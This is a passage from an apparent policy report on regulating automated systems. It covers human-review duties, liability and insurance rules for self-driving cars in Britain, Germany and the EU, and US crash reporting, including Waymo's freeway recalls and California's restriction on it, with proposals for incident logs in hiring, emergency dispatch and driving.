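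Only the state attorney general can enforce these duties, and companies usually get 60 days to correct a violation first. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would take two-fifths of a full-time post. New York City's experience suggests that this will not be enough.

Congress could still override some of these laws. The White House proposed a single federal standard in March 2026, and a draft bill from June would stop states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. Neither was binding as of mid-November, according to Legal 500's *The Machine Learning Curve* (2026).

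### What an oversight duty should specify

Colorado's act defines "meaningful human review" more precisely than the EU's rules do. The reviewer must be trained, have authority to approve, change or override the decision, and consider the primary evidence. She must know the system's purpose and limitations and the main factors behind its output, and she must not "default to the system output". But the act sets no minimum time per case and does not require anyone to measure what reviewers do. Without such measurements, an inspector could not tell whether a reviewer who agrees with the software 99 times in 100 is defaulting to it or whether the software is usually right.

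A duty that gave the reviewer real authority would make her refusal take effect at once, without a supervisor's consent. It would also bar employers from demanding written reasons only when she disagrees with the software, as the fire department did in the stroke example. Deployers could instead ask for reasons in a random sample of all decisions. No reviewer can change some choices, such as the cut-off score or the terms of Seattle's ambulance contract, so the rule should require the deployer to name the manager who sets them.

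The deployer should set the time per case by testing how long careful reviewers need to find known errors. Suppose the benefits office, whose single reviewer checks 1,600 claims in an eight-hour day, finds that a proper check takes three minutes. It would then need 80 hours of work a day, or ten reviewers. If it cannot pay for them, it should state publicly how many claims nobody checks. Emergency call-takers may not have extra minutes, so the rule for emergency calls should not let a department count a call-taker's approval as a safeguard, and should require the software to send the ambulance when its assessment is uncertain.

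The overseer needs to see the original evidence beside the software's version of it. A recruiter who saw the CV next to the extracted fields could notice the missing column. She would still not see that a whole group had a low pass rate, so the deployer should have someone else compare pass rates at each step.

Deployers should also measure overrides, but the override rate alone can mislead. If the benefits software is wrong in ten of every 200 claims, a perfect reviewer overrides 5 per cent of its recommendations. A reviewer who overturned ten correct recommendations and missed every error would have the same rate. The office therefore needs to know how many errors its reviewer catches and how many correct recommendations she overturns. It can plant known errors among her claims to measure the first, and have someone else recheck the claims she overturned to measure the second.

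The test needs enough planted errors to give a useful estimate of how many she catches. If she catches 10 of 50, her true rate probably lies between 9 and 31 per cent, which is enough to show that she is a poor safeguard at that pace. If she catches 2 of 10, her true rate could be almost anything up to about half. The office must also remove the planted errors before they affect anyone. A fire department cannot plant errors in live calls, but it can use recordings of old calls.

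Regulators could require a deployer to report the share of planted errors that its reviewers catch, and to state before use the share below which it will stop relying on those reviewers. They should not set a quota for overrides, since reviewers could meet it by overturning decisions at random. From December 2027, Article 27 will require European public bodies to describe their oversight arrangements before they start. If these bodies also reported the share of planted errors caught, a regulator could check whether the arrangements work.

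Small employers could fairly object to the cost. A café with 30 applicants cannot plant 50 errors, so its vendor would have to run the test for many customers, and the pooled data would have the drawbacks that New York's audits revealed. The result would show what reviewers can do under test conditions, so the café would still have to give its manager as much time per application as those reviewers had.

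## Naming the liable party in advance, with insurance and compensation

Even a deployer that tests its reviewers will harm some people, and the law has to decide who pays them. After the Florida Autopilot crash, it took six years for a jury to divide responsibility between the driver and Tesla, and the appeal is still open. A legislature can instead name the liable party in advance and require that party to carry insurance. Legislatures have done this mostly for cars. Britain has required drivers to insure against injuring others since 1930.

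### Fault, strict liability and no-fault compensation

The main difference between the possible rules is how much an injured person has to prove.

| Rule | What the injured person must prove | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Fault | Someone was careless, and this caused the harm | The careless person or company |
| Strict liability for a product | The product was defective, and the defect caused the harm | The maker |
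| Strict liability for an activity | The activity caused the harm | Whoever carries it on, such as a car's owner |
| No-fault compensation | The harm is of a kind the scheme covers | An insurer or a fund |

Chesterman (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and The Problem of Autonomy*, thinks negligence law, product liability and compulsory insurance can together deal with most harm from driverless cars. A dozen American states and some countries, including New Zealand, Israel and Sweden, already compensate people for road accidents or other injuries regardless of who was at fault.

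The choice between these rules depends on who can best prevent the harm and who can best absorb it. A vendor can change its software, which a pedestrian cannot even inspect. A vendor or insurer can also spread a loss that could ruin one person over thousands of customers. These are good reasons to make the vendor pay even when nobody can prove it was careless. They are weaker where the user could easily have prevented the harm, for example by installing an update.

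### A claim that is not worth bringing

Suppose a self-driving car hits a cyclist, who loses $100,000 in wages and medical bills. To prove that the software company was careless, her lawyers need its records and experts to interpret them, which will cost $60,000. They put her chance of success at 30 per cent. If each side pays its own lawyers, as is usual in the United States, the expected result of suing is:

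0.3 × $100,000 − $60,000 = −$30,000

So she doesn't sue, and a lawyer working for a share of the award would turn the case down for the same reason. The company pays nothing, whether or not it was careless.

Now suppose the car's insurer has to pay first. The cyclist only has to show that the car was driving itself and caused the crash. If that costs her $2,000, she is left with $98,000. The insurer takes over her claim against the software company but faces the same cost and odds, so it would not sue over one crash either. But if the same fault caused three such crashes among the cars it insures, one lawsuit could recover $300,000. The expected gain would then be $30,000, which gives the insurer a reason to sue.

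Liability rules also affect what the company does before any crash. Suppose it could have fixed the software fault for $50,000. If it expects nobody to sue, it saves money by leaving the fault in place. If it expects the insurer to sue, not fixing the fault will cost it $90,000 on average, plus its own legal fees. Under strict liability, the three crashes would cost it up to $300,000. A no-fault fund with the same levy for every company would compensate the cyclists but give the company no reason to fix the software, so the levy would have to rise with each company's accident record.

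The insurer recovers the rest of its costs through premiums. If one car in 10,000 causes a $100,000 loss each year, that adds $10 to each annual premium. The arrangement works less well if three different insurers cover the three crashes, because none of them sees a pattern or has a claim large enough to pursue. Insurers would have to share their crash data to detect one.

### The British model

Britain adopted the insurer-first rule in the *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018*. If an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer is liable for deaths, injuries and most damage to other property. The person in the driving seat can claim too. Clyde & Co's *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 completes journey and receives Royal Assent* (2018) calls this the "single insurer" approach, because the victim claims from one insurer whatever went wrong inside the car.

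The policy can exclude very little. If an insured person makes forbidden changes to the software, or fails to install an update that they should know is critical for safety, the insurer may refuse to compensate them. It must still compensate a pedestrian, but the policy may let it recover the money from the insured person. Some public bodies need not insure their vehicles, but a body that owns an uninsured car is itself liable. American agencies, by contrast, can often claim immunity.

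Once the insurer has paid, it can claim from anyone who would have been liable to the victim, such as the car maker. The 2018 Act does not make that claim easier to prove, so the insurer faces the same difficulties the cyclist would have faced. The insurer can also settle with her, so she may receive her money without anyone explaining what the software did.

The rule applies only to cars that the government recognises as able to drive themselves safely, and only while nobody needs to monitor them. It would not have covered Uber's test car in Tempe or the Tesla in Florida, because a person had to watch the road in both.

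The insurer-first rule does not settle who has committed an offence when a self-driving car runs a red light. Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a person who sits in position to control an authorised car while it drives itself is a "user-in-charge" and, with some exceptions, is not guilty of offences arising from how the car drives. Each authorised car must have an "authorised self-driving entity", according to Lewis Silkin's *Green light for self-driving cars* (2024). This company must have a good reputation and enough money to meet its obligations, and it will be listed on a public register, according to CMS's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*. If a car has no user-in-charge, a licensed operator must detect and deal with problems during the journey.

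A car with a user-in-charge may issue a "transition demand", which gives that person a set time to take over. The user's protection depends on that time being long enough. If it matched the average takeover time in research, slower drivers would become answerable for a car they did not yet control.

As of early December 2026, the government is bringing the 2024 Act into force in stages. Digital Policy Alert's *Sections 55 and 56 of Automated Vehicles Act entered into force* and *Part 5 (except sections 84 and 89(8)(b) and (10)) and section 93* record two of them, and Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK’s Self-Driving Regime* describes a third.

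| Rule | Status |
|---|---|
| Insurer pays first (2018 Act) | In force since 21 April 2021 |
| Tampering offence extended to self-driving software | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| Permits for automated taxis and buses | In force since 15 May 2026, but without the civil penalties |
| Limits on marketing driver assistance as self-driving | Start on 7 January 2027 |
| Protection of the user-in-charge | Does not appear to have started |

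JD Supra's *Robotaxis, ADAS and the regulatory framework for self-driving vehicles in Great Britain* reports that in the winter of 2025–26 many provisions of the Act were not yet in force and the government had yet to publish much of the detail. An online encyclopedia entry, *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, gives late 2027 as the new target for the whole system. So Britain has settled who compensates the victim but has not yet protected the person in the driving seat from prosecution.

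### The German model

German law makes a car's owner strictly liable for injuries the car causes and requires the owner to carry insurance. Chesterman notes that Japan has a similar system. In 2017 Germany allowed cars with roughly Level 3 automation. Their drivers must stay alert enough to take over when the car signals them to, or when it is obvious that they should.

A further amendment in 2021 allowed driverless cars in approved areas. Each car must have a "technical supervisor", a person who can switch it off remotely and approve manoeuvres it proposes. The owner must arrange this supervision and have insurance that also covers the supervisor.

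A supervisor in Germany has a job similar to that of the Waymo agent in Michigan who gave the wrong answer about a school bus. If the supervisor made the same mistake and the car hit a child, the family could claim compensation without finding out whether the supervisor or the software was at fault. But insurance does not protect against criminal charges, so prosecutors might still focus on the supervisor, as they did on Uber's test driver.

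### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

British and German law make it easy for the victim to claim but leave the insurer to pursue the manufacturer. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* makes claims against manufacturers easier. It replaces a 1985 law and applies to products put on the market from 9 December 2026. Software counts as a product, whether it runs on a device or on the vendor's servers, and a vendor of AI systems counts as a manufacturer. The claimant must prove that the product was less safe than people are entitled to expect and that the defect caused her harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

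Several of the directive's rules limit the excuses vendors can use. A manufacturer remains liable if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour, despite Matthias's argument that nobody controls a machine that learns. It also remains liable for defects that its own updates introduce, as Waymo's August 2025 release did. Warnings cannot make a defective product safe, and the misuse a manufacturer must anticipate includes lapses of concentration. Tesla's warnings to the driver in Florida would therefore have been a weaker defence under the directive.

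In the Florida case, Tesla owes only its own share of the compensation. Under the directive, the maker of a defective product owes the victim full compensation even if a third party, such as the driver, is also at fault. The maker could then try to recover some of it from the driver under national law.

The maker has a defence if the most advanced scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. A vendor of a learning system might rely on this, but it would have to prove that nobody could have discovered the defect, not just that its own engineers had missed it. Countries may remove the defence for some products, and Finland plans not to allow it, according to Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026).

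The directive also makes evidence easier to get. Once a claimant has shown that her case is plausible, a court can order the company to hand over relevant evidence, including documents it has to compile for the purpose. The court presumes that the product is defective if the company refuses or if the product lacks a legally required means of logging its operation. If the case is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect, or its causal role, is likely. She does not have to explain how the AI works. The company can rebut each presumption.

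If these rules cut the cyclist's costs from $60,000 to $40,000 and raised her chance of winning to 60 per cent, her expected gain would be $20,000, and she would sue. But courts still have to protect trade secrets and legal privilege, and Workday used privilege to keep its bias tests from the plaintiffs in California.

Each member state has to put the directive into its own law. In June 2026 Faegre Drinker counted 13 countries, including France and Spain, that had taken no meaningful public steps to do so. LexBlog's *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (2025), as updated in August 2026, lists Croatia, Hungary and Lithuania as having adopted their laws. Germany published its law on 27 October, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). German courts will be able to order suppliers and regulators to disclose evidence, even when they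 are not being sued. An independent expert can examine source code or training data, and at first only the other side's lawyers see the result. Sweden and Finland propose to ease the burden of proof wherever proof is difficult, not only where it is excessively difficult.

Products already on the market stay under the 1985 law, which left it unclear whether software was a product. A substantial change makes the software a new product, so vendors have a reason to avoid such changes, as they do under the AI Act's grace period.

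### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The new directive covers death, injury, damage to property that is not used only for professional purposes, and the loss of private data, but not discrimination or purely financial losses. The European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to help people who sue for fault under national law, but later withdrew it. It would have let courts order AI companies to provide evidence and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault caused the harm, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*.

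The European Commission formally withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive on 6 October 2025, according to EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025). The Commission thought governments were unlikely to agree on the proposal. The European Parliament's internal market committee had already called it premature and unnecessary (European Parliament, *AI liability directive*).

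A year later, some members of the Parliament asked the Commission to revive the proposal, but the Commission defended its decision (Soares, 2026, *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*). The Product Liability Directive already covers the example one Green member gave: "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). The better argument for a revival is that software can cause discrimination or loss of income without injuring anyone.

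### A computer driver with a human driver's duty of care

In *Liability Rules for Automated Vehicles*, Koopman and William Widen, a law professor, propose a rule for the United States that keeps fault but makes it much easier to prove. The law would treat the driving system as a "computer driver", which would be negligent whenever it drove less carefully than an attentive and unimpaired person would have in similar circumstances. The manufacturer would pay. Koopman (2023), in *A Liability (Duty of Care) Approach for Automated Vehicles in Three Parts*, stresses that the standard is a reasonable driver, not an average one.

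If a driverless car passes a stopped school bus with flashing lights and hits a child, a family bringing an American design-defect claim would have to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk, which means studying the software. Under Koopman and Widen's rule, they would have to show that a careful human driver would have waited for the bus. Courts routinely decide such cases about human drivers. A good average safety record would not excuse the manufacturer, just as years of careful driving do not excuse a person who runs a red light.

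In 2017 Tennessee legally defined the automated driving system as the driver, but the system has no money, so a victim also needs a company that is liable for it. Widen and Koopman (2023), in *Winning the Imitation Game*, argue that giving driving software its own legal category avoids the dispute over whether it is equipment, which the federal government regulates, or a driver, which the states regulate.

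Koopman and Widen have separate rules for cars that a person must supervise, to keep her from becoming a moral crumple zone. The first concerns whether the car monitors her attention effectively, and the second whether she could reasonably have known that she needed to intervene. In the Tempe crash, the first rule would direct attention to Uber, which filmed its operators but rarely watched the recordings, and the second to Vasquez, who was looking down.

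The proposal does not help a person whom even a careful human driver would have hit. She could argue that a car with better sensors than human eyes might have avoided her, but only in a product liability claim, which Koopman wants to reserve for unusual cases. British and German law would compensate her without requiring that argument.

### Lost job chances

None of these arrangements helps the warehouse applicant much. The Product Liability Directive excludes her loss, and Computer Weekly's *Produkthaftung und KI* notes that the directive would not cover a bad career tip from a language model either. Holding a "computer recruiter" to a human recruiter's duty of care would not help, because the law seldom requires human recruiters to read CVs carefully. Copying the human standard works only where that standard already protects people, as it does on the road.

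Her loss is also hard to price. Had her nine years of experience been recorded correctly, she would have been one of about 169 candidates for one job. If the job would have been worth $20,000 to her and each candidate had an equal chance, she lost about $118. Even if she was a strong candidate with a one-in-ten chance, she lost $2,000. An insurer would spend more investigating such a claim than paying it.

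A fixed sum for each breach would avoid the need to calculate an applicant's loss. American credit-reporting law already provides for this when a company wilfully breaks its rules. The sum should be large enough to make errors expensive for the vendor, but to claim it, the applicant would still need to learn that the software had misread her CV. A right to have the record corrected and her application reconsidered, as in Colorado's new law, would probably be more useful to her than insurance.

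### Delayed ambulances

A delayed ambulance can cause a physical injury, so liability rules fit it better. Suppose the stroke call happens in an EU country and the fire department bought its software in 2027. The directive would treat the software as a product. If the software is meant to prevent harm, as a smoke alarm is, a court must consider whether it failed to do so. The vendor could not reduce what it owes by blaming the call-taker. But the directive does not cover services as such, so it would not apply to an ambulance company or a nurse line. The fire department would be liable only under national law, unless it had developed the software itself.

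Proving the cause would be harder. In an invented example, 100 people with similar strokes wait 40 minutes for an ambulance, and 25 of them recover their speech. With a prompt ambulance, 40 would have recovered. The delay harmed 15 of the 75 who did not recover, but nobody can tell which 15, so the chance that it harmed any one of them is one in five. A court that asks whether the delay was the likely cause would reject all 75 claims, even under the directive's eased standard.

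A no-fault fund could pay each of the 75 people a fifth of their loss. If each lost $100,000, the fund would pay them $20,000 each, or $1.5 million in total, which equals the harm the delay caused. Some of the money would go to people a faster ambulance would not have helped. To deter delays, the fund would have to collect the $1.5 million from the vendors and departments responsible for them. The fund would also need records of how long each patient waited, which Seattle does not collect for ambulances ordered by its nurse line.

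The Product Liability Directive allows countries to set up funds for victims of defective products when nobody can be held liable or the liable company is insolvent. In a non-binding request, Germany's parliament asked the government to consider a privately financed fund and compulsory insurance for the EU representatives of foreign manufacturers. At a hearing in April 2026, the German consumer federation suggested a fund similar to the one that protects travellers when a tour operator fails, according to the Bundestag's *Novelle des Produkthaftungsrechts unterschiedlich bewertet* (2026). None of these proposals would cover a late ambulance if the software worked properly but the department had too few crews.

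### Cost, innovation and care

At the same hearing, a representative of the German chambers of commerce warned that the new law could make products more expensive and hurt Germany as a place to do business. Prices may well rise. Chesterman expects accident costs to move from drivers' premiums to manufacturers' insurance, then back to drivers through car prices. But the cyclist's $100,000 loss occurs under any rule, and making her bear it only keeps it out of the price of the car.

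Some writers worry more that liability will keep useful products off the market. *Self driving cars and the chilling effect of liability law* (2015) warned that manufacturers might hesitate to sell fully self-driving cars because victims would sue them instead of drivers. Waymo has since put 3,000 cars on American roads, where injured people can sue it, but its success doesn't show how many smaller companies stayed away. The concern is reasonable, because a maker whose cars crash a third as often as human drivers pays for those crashes and receives nothing for the ones it prevents. Insurance can partly correct this, because buyers will pay more for safer cars if the premiums are lower.

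Clear rules may help companies use AI. Computer Weekly cites a survey in which 53 per cent of German companies named uncertainty about legal hurdles and unclear rules as the greatest obstacle to using it. The figure does not distinguish companies that want clearer rules from those that want fewer.

People may also take less care if someone else will pay. British law reduces the compensation of an injured person who contributed to the accident, and gives the person in charge nothing if the accident was wholly due to her negligence in letting the car drive itself when it should not have. The Product Liability Directive also allows a reduction for the victim's own fault. Neither rule gives a deployer a reason to take care. A fire department that expects the vendor to pay every claim has less reason to give its call-takers more than four seconds. To avoid this, the law would have to let the vendor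 recover part of the money from a department that had misused the software.

### Contracts that shift liability

Vendors and deployers can also move the cost between themselves through an indemnity clause, in which one company promises to reimburse another for claims. Under the Product Liability Directive, no contract can limit what a company owes the injured person, but the directive expressly allows a manufacturer to agree not to recover compensation from a small firm whose software it uses. Faegre Drinker advises companies to allocate the risks in their contracts with suppliers and distributors.

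Such clauses do little harm if they place the cost on the company that can prevent the accident. But suppose a town buys emergency call software under a contract that makes it reimburse the vendor for every claim. The software has a fault that will cause three injuries, each leading to a $100,000 claim, and the vendor could fix the fault for $50,000. The vendor pays the victims $300,000 and bills the town. The victims are compensated, but the vendor has no financial reason to fix the software, and the town cannot examine it.

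The town could refuse to sign, but a small one may have few vendors to choose from and no lawyer who knows the subject. Legislatures could void such clauses where the harm comes from a defect the deployer could not reasonably have found. The vendor could still require the town to pay for the town's own mistakes, such as switching off a safety check or ignoring an update.

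## Incident reports, independent investigation and the power to stop a system

A court can divide the cost of a crash between two companies, and an insurer can compensate the victim within weeks, without anyone finding out how to prevent the next crash. Prevention requires a record that survives the accident, an investigator who finds the causes without also deciding whom to punish, and a regulator who can restrict the system until someone has corrected the fault. Investigation must be separate from punishment because people who fear punishment have a reason to hide what they know.

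Aviation has incident reports, independent investigation and the power to stop a system. Search teams needed almost two years to find the flight recorders of Air France Flight 447 on the Atlantic seabed. Automatic messages from the aircraft had already pointed to the airspeed sensors, but investigators needed the recorders to learn what the pilots did with the controls and when the stall warning stopped. Under an international convention, such investigators must work to prevent accidents and leave blame to others. Regulators can ground every aircraft of a type that has a dangerous fault. American rules for driverless cars come fairly close to this arrangement, though they divide the functions among several agencies.

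### The federal crash-reporting order

Since 2021, a standing order from NHTSA, the federal regulator of car safety, has required companies to report crashes involving driverless cars and the more serious crashes involving driver-assistance systems. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) records that on 23 January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. Waymo told NHTSA that day and filed the report the order requires on 28 January, the same day NHTSA opened an investigation.

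The company writes the report itself and has to state the software version, whether the car was operating under the conditions it was designed for, and which police force or other agency is investigating, as one report reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026) shows. The public sees less than the regulator does. The published account of a collision with a pickup truck in Austin, which Platform Aeronaut also reproduces, omits the day and the street names, so a witness would struggle to match the report to the crash.

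In June 2025 NHTSA raised the threshold for reporting. Companies no longer have to report a driverless car's minor contacts that cause less than about $1,000 of damage, and they have five days instead of one to report serious crashes. The change reduces paperwork, but it means that incident counts from before and after it can't be compared directly. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety judged only about a fifth of the earlier incidents worth reporting, and a threshold that strict would have cut the count by more than three-quarters without making any car safer.

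Crash counts can also rise while driving improves. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* reports that crashes involving Waymos in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the company added cars, but that the rate per million miles has been falling. Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) reports that Waymos were involved in 536 (94 per cent) of the 572 crashes on the state's dashboard for 2026 up to 19 November. Waymo also runs most of the state's driverless taxis, so that share means little without the miles each company drove.

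The federal order also covers only crashes. A taxi that drives through a closed work zone or passes a stopped school bus without crashing does not trigger a report. In April 2026 California adopted rules that go further. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists system failures, hard braking and cars that get stuck among the events companies must report, and companies must also report the miles they drive. Even these rules might miss a car that enters a work zone smoothly because its software has detected nothing wrong. The department can demand information about a particular incident, but only after it learns that the incident happened.

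### A regulator and a safety board

Two federal agencies are investigating the Santa Monica crash. NHTSA is examining whether the car was cautious enough for a street with children and a crossing guard, whether its software keeps to speed limits near schools, and how the car responded after the impact. If NHTSA finds a safety defect, it can press for a recall and then, if necessary, order one.

The NTSB, the transportation safety board, has no power to stop a system. It establishes what happened, names a probable cause and recommends changes to companies and governments. Its preliminary account covers people as well as software. The NTSB reports that the car was travelling at 17 mph, and that after the collision a remote assistance agent in Novi, Michigan, called 911 and later sent the car instructions for reaching the kerb. The child had minor injuries.

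The board normally makes the company a party to the investigation because the company's engineers can explain its data, but it excludes lawyers and insurers. After the 2018 crash in Tempe, this approach produced the second-by-second account of Uber's software and the evidence about Uber's supervision of its test drivers. Because plaintiffs cannot use the board's reports in lawsuits for damages, a company risks less by cooperating. But the board investigates only a small share of road crashes, and it could not make Uber or NHTSA follow its recommendations.

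### How Waymo lost access to California's freeways

Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in November 2025. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, and later press reports describe this sequence of events in 2026.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In six incidents in Phoenix, Waymos pass ramp-closure signs and enter planned work zones |
| From 20 April | Waymo's safety committee restricts freeway driving until the company has made changes |
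| 18 May | Seven Waymos in the San Francisco Bay Area drive between cones into lanes under construction |
| 19 May | The committee restricts freeway driving again |
| 8 June | Waymo decides to recall 3,871 vehicles |
| 16 to 29 June | Waymo updates their software |
| 25 June | Waymo starts to return to freeways |
| 5 November | Three Waymos enter a closed work zone on US Route 101 near Burlingame |
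| 6 November | A Waymo tries to pass highway patrol vehicles that are slowing traffic on Interstate 280 |
| 11 November | California's DMV bars Waymo from driverless operation and testing on all the state's freeways |
| 17 November | The order becomes public, and Waymo says it has stopped freeway rides in other states too |
| 19 November | Waymo files two more recalls |

Waymo said in the June filing that its software had given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, had failed to recognise the work zones, or both. One passenger, Elliot Slade, told CBS News (*California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*) that his taxi sped up among construction signs in May while police chased it. The update made cars slow down when they might be in a work zone. Press reports, including Holt's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (29 July 2026),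 dated the return to freeways to July, about a month after Waymo's own date, perhaps because most passengers had to wait longer.

After the November incidents, the DMV said that Waymo's driverless freeway operations posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" and that the incidents had followed "prior restrictions and corrective actions", according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations* (2026). The June filing mentions only restrictions that Waymo's own committee imposed, so it is unclear whether the state had intervened in the spring.

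Waymo replied that the work-zone incidents on Route 101 had involved no injuries or collisions, which is weak reassurance. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026) reports that Waymo's new recall filing lists eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. Even if each incident had carried a 20 per cent risk of a collision, there would have been about a 9 per cent chance of no collisions in all 11. The three on 9 November also show that Waymo's cars were still using freeways four days after the incident near Burlingame.

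*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the two new recalls cover all 4,488 of Waymo's driverless vehicles. The first concerns closed freeway lanes, and Waymo is still working on the remedy. The second concerns police officers who direct traffic by hand. In May a Waymo stopped for an officer, then moved off and crashed after other traffic blocked its view of the officer. *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (The Straits Times) reports that Waymo finished the update for the second recall on 6 November. The public therefore learned of that recall six months after the crash and two weeks after the repair. There was no report by early December that the DMV had lifted the freeway restriction.

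### What the permit added to the recalls

In the spring Waymo acted faster than any regulator, taking its cars off freeways the day after the incursions in the Bay Area. But it also decided for itself when the problem was solved. It began returning to freeways four days before the last car received the update, although the cars that went back first may already have had it. NHTSA (2026) acknowledged the recall in a letter that asked Waymo to check the details against its own records. The process did not require the regulator to test the repair before the cars returned.

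The permit shifted the burden of proof to Waymo. After a recall, NHTSA has to gather evidence that a remedy failed, as it began to do with school buses almost a year after that update. Under the freeway order, Waymo has to show the DMV that its cars can detect and respond to work zones and emergency vehicles, and the cars stay off freeways until the department accepts the evidence. The department acted within six days of the incident near Burlingame.

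The restriction was also narrow. California's new rules allow the DMV to limit where, when and how fast a company's cars drive, and how many it runs, without suspending the whole permit. Waymo could keep providing more than half a million rides a week on other streets. A regulator that can only shut down a service may hesitate to act, since passengers would lose a service whose cars crash less often than human drivers. The evidence for that safety advantage is weaker on freeways, because the independent study of Waymo's safety left them out.

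Losing access to freeways costs Waymo more than a traffic ticket would, enough to give it a reason to fix the fault. Philip Koopman called the order "more of a firm hand than we've seen before" and noted that Waymo needs freeways to reach airports, according to WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026).

The order has kept Waymo's driverless cars off California freeways, and so out of freeway work zones. Any improvement in the software will become clear only after the cars return. If the DMV publishes its reasons for letting them back but not the evidence, outsiders will still be unable to judge the software fix.

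The power to restrict a system after its release matters because testing beforehand can reveal only common faults. According to Inside Global Tech, a law firm's blog, California requires a company to complete at least 100,000 test miles before it can deploy an ordinary driverless car commercially. Waymo's fleet now covers that distance in about four hours. A fault that occurs once in a million miles would probably go unnoticed in testing and then appear in the fleet every other day.

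The DMV also has no authority outside California. When the state revoked Uber's testing permission in 2016, Uber moved its cars to Arizona, partly because regulation there was light, and one of them killed Elaine Herzberg there. Waymo voluntarily stopped its freeway rides in other states, but another company might not have.

### Hiring and emergency calls

No law in the United States requires an employer or vendor to report that its hiring software wrongly rejected people. If the warehouse retailer's vendor discovered that its parser had skipped side columns for a year, it could fix the code without telling anyone. Emergency dispatch services also have few reporting duties, and in Seattle nobody tracks how long callers wait for ambulances that the nurse line orders.

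The EU's AI Act will require vendors of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to regulators. Its definition of a serious incident includes breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, so discrimination by a hiring tool could qualify. In practice the duty will affect hiring and dispatch software only from December 2027, when the high-risk rules begin to apply. Vendors can report only the incidents they learn about, and an applicant who doesn't know that software rejected her cannot alert them.

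Voluntary databases fill part of the gap by collecting news articles. The AI Incident Database entry on Waymo's work-zone incursions lists Reuters, CNBC and Wall Street Journal articles about the same June recall, which journalists could cover because the recall filing was public. Without a compulsory filing, a harm usually enters such a database only if a victim or a reporter notices it. Nobody has to check the entries against evidence, so the OECD entry on Seattle could wrongly include the lawsuit over Pamela Hogan's death among the software's effects. Researchers can use these databases to decide where to look, but not to determine how common a failure is or what caused it.

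### Learning from failures as aviation does

Macrae (2022), in *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems*, argues that research on AI risk has focused on ethical principles, liability and technical assurance, and neglected how organisations contribute to failures and learn from them. He analysed 48 reports and other documents about the Tempe crash and grouped the causes into five kinds: structural, organisational, technological, epistemic (what people knew or failed to know) and cultural.

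The case supports Macrae's emphasis on organisations. Uber's cars had driven the same test circuit about 50,000 times, yet the software made no provision for people crossing outside crosswalks. Uber could release new software onto public roads before it had passed a fixed set of track tests, and operators who saw a safety problem had no power to halt testing. Experience improves a fleet only if someone records it and someone else has to act on it. However, Macrae studied a single, unusually scrutinised crash, so his analysis cannot show how common these weaknesses are in companies that nobody has investigated.

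In 2017 Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka, who study the ethics of robots, suggested that every robot carry an "ethical black box" that records its sensor readings and decisions. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman has proposed a National Algorithms Safety Board modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board. Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential system where pilots and air traffic controllers can report near misses and their own mistakes. The aviation regulator generally does not penalise someone who promptly reports an unintentional violation. A similar arrangement would suit dispatchers who accepted a bad prompt, or remote agents who realised too late what a question had meant.

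The comparison with aviation fits some fields better than others. A plane crash is obvious, but a hiring failure can go unnoticed because each rejection may look reasonable. An incident in hiring therefore has to be a pattern of decisions. The retailer's impact ratio of 0.6, with a gap too large to attribute to chance, could trigger a report even though nobody could point to a single rejection as wrong. Emergency services could use a simpler trigger and immediately review any case in which someone calls 911 again after a dispatcher has sent them to the nurse line. Pamela Hogan called back several times while she waited.

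### A minimum log for each field

An investigator needs enough information to reconstruct the decision and find out who could have changed it. The failures in each field suggest what a log should contain at a minimum.

| Field | What to record | What should trigger a report |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring | The original CV and the extracted fields, answers, score, cut-off, software version, and whether a person opened the file | A significant gap between groups, or an error that affected many applicants |
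| Emergency calls | The call, each prompt and its time, the dispatcher's response, and the arrival of any ambulance | A transferred caller who rings back or turns out to need an ambulance |
| Disaster warnings | The forecast and threshold, the times of request and sending, and the target area at each stage | An alert that reaches the wrong area or arrives after the danger |
| Partly automated cars | Speed, what the sensors detected, warnings, and signs of the driver's attention | A serious crash, or repeated lockouts of the same driver |
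| Driverless taxis | Software version, what the software detected, questions to remote agents, what the agents saw, their answers and their workload | A crash, entry into a closed road, or an illegal pass of a school bus |

Officials took months to settle on an explanation of where Los Angeles County's alert lost its map. A record of the target area at each stage would have shown this quickly. The log should also include the agent's workload, because otherwise an investigator might blame her for a mistake that the staffing made likely.

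The software version matters because an investigator may want to rerun the same input. Rerunning it also requires the vendor to keep the old version working, which pymetrics had not fully done when Bommasani and colleagues had it rescore past applicants. The record should last as long as a claim might take, and for hiring, California's four years is a better model than the AI Act's six months.

### Objections

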